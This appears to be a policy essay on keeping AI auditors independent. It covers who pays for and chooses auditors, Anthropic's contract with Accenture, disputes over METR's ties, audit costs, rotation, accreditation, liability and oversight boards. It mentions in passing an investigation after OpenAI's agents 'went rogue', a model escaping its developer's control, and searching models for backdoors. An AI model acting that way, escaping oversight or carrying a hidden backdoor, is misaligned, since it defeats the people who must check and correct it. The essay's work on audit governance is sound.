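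Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays. Suppose the hiring model is a borderline case and any one auditor has a 20% chance of approving it. If the company can sound out four auditors before signing a contract, and their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The company would probably get its approval even if every auditor were honest.

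The most direct evidence comes from pollution audits. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire their own auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. They were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their plants cut pollution.

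The experiment changed all these rules at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. It also concerned a quantity that a second person could measure again. The same is true of an impact ratio, but not of the risk that a model will escape its developer's control.

Payment by the client doesn't always corrupt an audit. One study of financially distressed US companies found that auditors who earned more from selling a client other services were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. This is probably because US accountants who approve bad accounts can be sued or lose their licence. AI auditors face few such threats, so the financial evidence probably makes client-paid AI audits look safer than they are.

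### Anthropic hires Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators who will test its models' safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

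Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and says neither exists yet. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a third-party auditor has no user interest in the product, so Accenture is hard to describe as one, even if someone else paid for the work.

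Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. But a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt the sales of a consultancy that helps clients install it.

A month later, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators, which include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive without Anthropic's fees, but the Faculty team may depend on them, and Andersen's history suggests that the team's dependence matters more than the firm's.

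### The dispute over METR

METR takes no fees from AI companies and has years of experience with their models, but it is small and socially close to the people it evaluates. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he named METR as an example and compared the role to that of bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

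Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that RAND and Coefficient had tacitly agreed where the money would go, but admits having no proof. These links show how few funders the field has, but not that any of them influenced METR's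 findings.

Other critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supported much of the research on AI risk. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. She adds that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

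METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second reply addresses the concern about the investigation itself, but the same investigator should stay out of any later work on OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating models. That fairly explains why the ties exist, but they can still do harm.

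People who distrust effective altruists fear that they will exaggerate the danger, while Gyges fears that METR will go easy on its friends. METR's public criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against Gyges's fear, but readers can't see which questions METR decided not to ask.

Gyges is most persuasive about METR's lack of power. Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has acknowledged that needing to keep good relations affected how often it challenged redactions in its four-company pilot. A contract could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and until the report is published. Gyges also suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would cost little and settle some of the dispute.

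Embedding auditors may make the social problem worse. Chiodo warns that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting that risk. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The argument is good, but Apollo has an interest in it because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher. If it audited a company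 that used Watcher, it would be judging its own work.

OpenAI has spread the work more widely, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Having four assessors would make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem by dismissing one, provided their areas of work overlap.

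### What audits cost and who can do them

Audits of frontier developers need skilled people and a lot of computing power. Three people spent six days on site investigating OpenAI's agents. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they also used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits to run its models. OpenAI's own models did much of the reading, and the investigators warned that this could weaken their inquiry.

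For its longer-term work, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. These figures cover very different things, but they give an idea of the scale:

| Work | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Credits for the OpenAI investigation | $400,000 |
| One level 1 audit on the AI Assurance Levels scale | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| One of METR's main lines of work for a year | About $5 million |
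| Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity | At least $1 billion over five years |

Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, enough to fund 40 lines of work at METR's estimate of what each costs. That much money could transform the field, so it matters who controls the money.

Auditors are scarcer than funding. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and six of them now work inside Anthropic. Placing six people at each of the six companies in the Accord would take 36, more than METR's whole staff. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that the people who could fill such teams often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

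Good tests are also in short supply. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. That would have required more hard tasks, so METR relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. An independent evaluator that runs out of hard tests ends up depending on the company's evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

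### Changing who pays and who chooses

Under pooled funding, each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors, so no auditor would depend on a single client. But if contributions are voluntary, a large company can threaten to leave after a bad report, so the fund is secure only if the law requires developers to pay. Government funding avoids that threat but exposes auditors to politics. For example, officials who dislike effective altruism could cut off a competent evaluator because of its staff's beliefs. Donations have problems too, as the ties between Coefficient's funders and Anthropic show.

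The problem with free model access is easier to fix. Evaluators have to run a model to test it, and free credits are a favour only if the company can withhold them. Kahn notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models are already expected to give outside evaluators free access. If a fixed rule gave every qualified evaluator the same amount of credit, no company could use credits as a reward.

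A third party could also assign the auditor, as in Gujarat, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain bonds, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never adopted the plan. Assignment would suit New York City's bias audits, which many firms could carry out from a table of applicants and results. It is harder for frontier developers, because few organisations can do the work and a company may have a legitimate security objection to one of them. The assigning body could let a company reject one auditor from a vetted list, with the reasons published.

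Rotation limits how close an auditor and a client can become. US law makes the partner in charge of a listed company's audit step aside after five years, and EU law generally makes such companies change their audit firm after ten. Five years is far too long for embedded AI auditors, because friendships form and models change quickly. But a new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. The investigators at OpenAI misunderstood "PHASEONE" until their third visit, and frequent rotation would produce more mistakes like that. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

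### Accreditation and liability

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of audit quality. These proposals are sensible, but Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry requirements tend to favour firms that already meet them. Desai says standards should remain practical for smaller developers, but small audit firms and nonprofits may have just as much trouble with the cost.

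Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It covers auditors' competence and adds to the general rules for certifiers. Under those general rules, a certifier that has advised a company on its management system should normally wait two years before certifying it. A national accreditation body checks whether the certifier meets these requirements.

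An accredited certifier can still be the wrong auditor for a model, because it may be very good at sampling management records but not know how to search for a backdoor. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 wouldn't reveal this gap. Accreditation also doesn't change who pays, because the audited company still chooses its certifier. For the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra considers much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because the methods aren't settled, and an accreditation body can't test whether auditors follow methods that nobody has agreed on.

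Legal liability would punish careless audits afterwards. If an auditor approved the hiring model without checking whether the company had left rejected women out of the data, those women might sue the auditor as well as the employer. They would probably struggle to win in a US court today. Since a 1931 New York ruling, many courts have restricted negligence claims against auditors by non-clients, partly because one mistake could lead to unlimited claims.

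A new law could widen AI auditors' liability, but auditors might respond by narrowing the scope of their work, filling reports with disclaimers or refusing the riskiest clients, where an audit would do the most good. One large lawsuit could also destroy a nonprofit with 35 employees. A cap on damages and compulsory insurance would limit these problems. Liability works better for skipped checks than for mistaken forecasts, because a court can establish that an auditor never opened the data.

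### Auditors whom nobody invited

Academics and journalists avoid a conflict of interest over fees because the company they audit doesn't hire them, but it can still obstruct their work. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Companies can also ban researchers from creating false accounts, which they may need for a test with invented job applicants.

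US criminal law is now less of a threat to outside auditors. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles asked a federal court whether this could be a crime. In 2020 the judge found that breaking a website's terms of service in this way did not violate the federal hacking law. A company can still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

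A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test a system in good faith. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage supports one for auditors whose findings companies don't want to hear. The main objection is that an attacker could pose as a researcher, or that a well-meaning researcher could publish a dangerous method. The law could therefore limit protection to people who register their tests with an independent body, avoid harming users and give the company time to fix serious flaws. Even with that protection, outsiders would have only black-box access.

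### Who would check the auditors

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The think tank works on the rules for audits and wants frontier audits to become universal. It plans pilot projects but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. It also helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, which Brundage considers an early "bronze standard".

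AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to find neutral funders. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, some current and former employees of AI companies, and AIUC, the startup behind the AIUC-1 certification. Several developers have offered it free credits. AVERI discloses this and says that no donor provides most of its money. But AIUC would benefit if more companies had to buy audits, and Coefficient's links to Anthropic raise the same questions as they do for METR.

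Brundage proposes an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. He wants it to pay better than government to attract technical experts, while remaining democratically accountable. It could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Raji and colleagues had proposed an audit oversight board for AI in 2022. Theirs would also help auditors get access to companies' systems. Auditors need that help more in AI than in finance, where company law already gives them a right to see the books.

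PCAOB inspections find a lot of bad work but haven't ended it. In 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An inspector of AI audits would need to see the confidential evidence as well as the published report, and AI companies may resist giving another organisation access.

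The industry could instead set up its own standards body. The usual model in finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most US securities brokers must join. Its members fund it, and it writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could decide what auditors must be allowed to see, keep a list of qualified auditors and collect the fees, so that no company paid its own auditor directly. It could use technical staff from the companies and revise its rules faster than a legislature could.

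The White House also favors self-regulation by the industry. But FINRA has power over brokers because the law makes them join and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have neither advantage. Its largest members could weaken a rule by threatening to leave, or write requirements that they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford.

The history of accounting shows the risk of letting an industry oversee its own auditors. Before 2002, large US audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen, Enron's auditor, became public about a month after Enron went bankrupt. Elon Musk has suggested, according to Curi, that American and Chinese AI developers review each other's models. That arrangement would have a different weakness, because rivals have a motive to find fault and to learn secrets. An AI standards body would be more credible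 if people from outside the industry held most of its board seats and a government agency could overrule it.
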